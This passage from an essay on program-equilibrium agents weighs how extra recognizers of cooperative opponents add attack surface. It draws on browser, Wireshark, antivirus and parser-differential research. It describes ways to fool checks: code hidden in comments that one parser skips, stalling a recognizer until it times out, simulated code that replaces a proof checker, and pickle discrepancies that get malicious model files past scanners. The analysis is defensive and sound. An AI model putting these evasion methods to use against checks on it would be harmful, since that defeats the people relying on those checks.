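In theory, *p* is often close to zero. Oesterheld showed that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, with the ε-grounded FairBot and with CIMCIC, an agent that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, so adding a simulator to FairBot gains nothing against them. No added recognizer gains anything against a CliqueBot either. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does.

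In practice, a simulator still helps with opponents such as large neural networks, and a text comparison helps when FairBot's limit on proof length is too low for it to recognize copies of itself.

Some recognizers have a *q* above zero even without a flaw. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 cooperates by chance with one defector in 20. If 40% of opponents are defectors, it loses 0.02 points per game this way, so the simulator produces a net gain only if *p* is above 2%.

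Wide use of a recognizer raises *q* further, because an attacker can reuse one flaw against every agent that has it. Each successful cheat earns one point more than honest cooperation, so a flaw that takes 1,000 points' worth of work to find is not worth the work against one agent that plays 50 games. It is well worth the work if thousands of agents run the same code. Other defectors can also copy the trick once they have seen it.

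Meanwhile *p* may fall, because honest authors can read the agent's source and write their programs to suit a recognizer it already had. Popular code gets more review and faster repairs, as Cooper said of security software, but the repairs help only agents whose authors install them.

### Evidence from browsers and network software

Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, similarly weighed the benefits of web browser features against their security risks. Browsers let almost any website use almost any feature, including making a phone vibrate or measuring the light in the room. They examined 74 groups of features, called standards. To estimate the benefit of each standard, two people independently judged whether websites still worked without it, and they agreed 97% of the time. To estimate the security risk, the researchers counted known vulnerabilities,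 published attacks and the lines of code in Firefox that served only that standard.

Blocking 15 of the 74 standards removed half of this code and 52% of the code paths linked to past vulnerabilities, while 94.7% of the tested websites worked as before. Standards with more code tended to have had more vulnerabilities, though the relationship was moderate. Past vulnerabilities are an imperfect measure of risk, since they partly reflect where people have looked. Even so, rarely needed features accounted for a large share of the known risk, and an agent's author has reason to suspect the same of a recognizer that rarely finds a new cooperator.

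Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, has separate code for each protocol it can read. Wireshark's *Security* explains that most programs have only small sections that handle outside data, but Wireshark has more than 2.5 million lines of such code. Its developers say that automated inspections found fewer defects in Wireshark than in other well-known open-source programs. If so, Wireshark has many security flaws mainly because so much of its code handles outside data. The developers also acknowledge that some contributors are novices and that people add new protocols all the time.

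A Wireshark update in April 2026 fixed 43 security problems. Of these, 37 were each in code for a single protocol, file format or audio codec, so a program that couldn't read that format would not have had the flaw. Wireshark lists 11 of the 43 as infinite loops and four as possibly letting an attacker run code.

The number of known flaws also depends heavily on how hard people search. Wireshark's *Security Advisories* lists eight numbered notices for 2025, and the numbering for 2026 had passed 130 by November. That month's update alone fixed 39 security issues, according to Linuxiac's *Wireshark 4.6.10 Packet Analyzer Fixes 39 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Wireshark attributes the large number to an internal review and to outside researchers using AI. The April update added no new protocols, so most of the 43 flaws it fixed had probably been there for some time. An agent's *q* can likewise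 rise sharply even if nobody changes its code.

A format's complexity matters as well as the number of formats. The PDF standard runs to 984 pages, and Wallach (2025), in *Parsers*, reports that one research programme found more than 100 ambiguities in it. Three small recognizers may therefore be safer than a single very complicated one.

### Flaws that recognizers share

Antivirus scanners often miss the same file, so requiring every scanner's approval helps less than the table suggests. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov changed the information about a file's type or structure and left the virus inside untouched. They found 45 ways to hide a virus by doing this, at least one for every file format they tried, and each of the 36 scanners they tested missed some of the altered files. Some alterations fooled only one scanner, but another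 fooled 35.

A more recent trick uses a ZIP archive whose contents are falsely marked as uncompressed. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reports that around 60 of 63 antivirus products missed malware hidden this way, although the victim's computer needs a special program to open the archive.

One reason for such shared failures is that different antivirus brands may use the same code. Koret (2014), in *Breaking Antivirus Software*, lists G-Data, Qihoo 360, eScan and F-Secure as companies whose products used the same engine. A proof search and a simulator have less in common than two antivirus products do, but in one agent they may use the same parser, and their author's misunderstanding of the game's rules could affect both.

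### How recognizers interfere with each other

The comparison of *p* and *q* assumes that adding a recognizer leaves the others unchanged. In a real agent, one recognizer can use up the time that another needs. Suppose an agent has 10 seconds to decide and searches for a proof before it simulates its opponent. If an honest opponent is hard to reason about, the proof search may use all 10 seconds, even though the simulator would have recognized the opponent in one. Adding the proof search then makes the agent reject a cooperator that it used to accept.

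If an agent requires approval from several recognizers but ignores any that run out of time, an attacker can stall the strictest one and then has to fool only the others. Such an agent should count a timeout as a rejection.

When recognizers share memory, an attack through one can also corrupt another. If the simulator runs the opponent's code in the agent's own process, that code could replace the proof checker with a function that always returns "yes", much as MeasureBot replaced its opponent's move function. Even a verified checker would then be useless, and requiring both recognizers to approve would not help. Running the simulator last protects the checker for one game, but if the same process plays the next game, the replacement will still be in place.

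Two recognizers may also parse the same file differently, much as CloneBot's check and Python did in 2020. If an agent screens source code before simulating it, an attacker can try to hide dangerous code in text that the screening routine treats as a comment.

Ali and colleagues describe a similar attack on Apple's iOS, which had at least four parsers for XML, the format in which apps list their permissions. The parsers disagreed about where some malformed comments began and ended. An app could therefore give itself access it should not have had by listing permissions that one parser skipped as a comment and another accepted as real.

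Parsers from a single project can disagree too. Python comes with three modules that read pickle, its standard format for saving objects. At a May 2026 workshop, Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas reported 14 new discrepancies between these modules (abstract in LangSec 2026). Attackers could use four of the discrepancies to get malicious files past scanners like those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

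Extra recognizers can also make an agent harder for others to recognize. To prove that the agent cooperates, a FairBot has to show that one recognizer will approve the FairBot and that any recognizers run before it will finish. PrudentBot must also prove that the agent defects against DefectBot, so it has to show that all of the agent's recognizers reject DefectBot.

### Separate budgets, a shared parser and exact tests first

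Running each recognizer in its own process, with its own time and memory limits, prevents most of this interference, but each recognizer gets a smaller share of the agent's time and memory. If three recognizers split 10 seconds equally, the agent rejects an honest opponent that it can accept only through a proof that takes five seconds to find. Running the recognizers in parallel avoids this if the agent has enough processors.

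Separate processes can also have different privileges. Wireshark's *Development/Security* explains that only a small program for capturing traffic needs administrator rights, so the millions of lines of code that interpret it can run without those rights.

The agent can parse a file once and give all its recognizers the same syntax tree so that they don't read the file differently, but a flaw in the shared parser then affects every recognizer. Two of the flaws that Wireshark fixed in April were in decompression code outside any single protocol's dissector. Sharing is safest when the parser is small and well tested, or when a reliable tool generates it from a formal grammar. Wireshark generates the code for many protocols from formal descriptions.

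Ali and colleagues acknowledge that adding grammar-based parsers to existing software makes it slower and more complex, though they expect both effects to be small for large programs. In another LangSec workshop paper, J. Peter Brady and Sean Smith reduce the overhead by not rechecking data that has not changed. In an agent, only a recognizer that edits the opponent's code would have to check that code again.

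The agent should also run fast, exact tests first. If the opponent's text matches the agent's own or an approved program's, the agent can cooperate at once without running any complicated code, which leaves more of its computing budget for unfamiliar programs. This does not make the agent safer against attackers, because a hostile program fails the comparison and the agent then runs the recognizer that the program was built to fool.

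To make an agent safer, its author has to restrict the later recognizers or leave them out. Snyder and colleagues built a browser extension that blocks risky features by default and lets users enable them for particular websites. An agent can't know which strangers to trust before inspecting them, but it may know how much is at stake, so it could accept one recognizer's approval in small games, require two in larger ones, and cooperate only with exact copies when a mistake would be very harmful.
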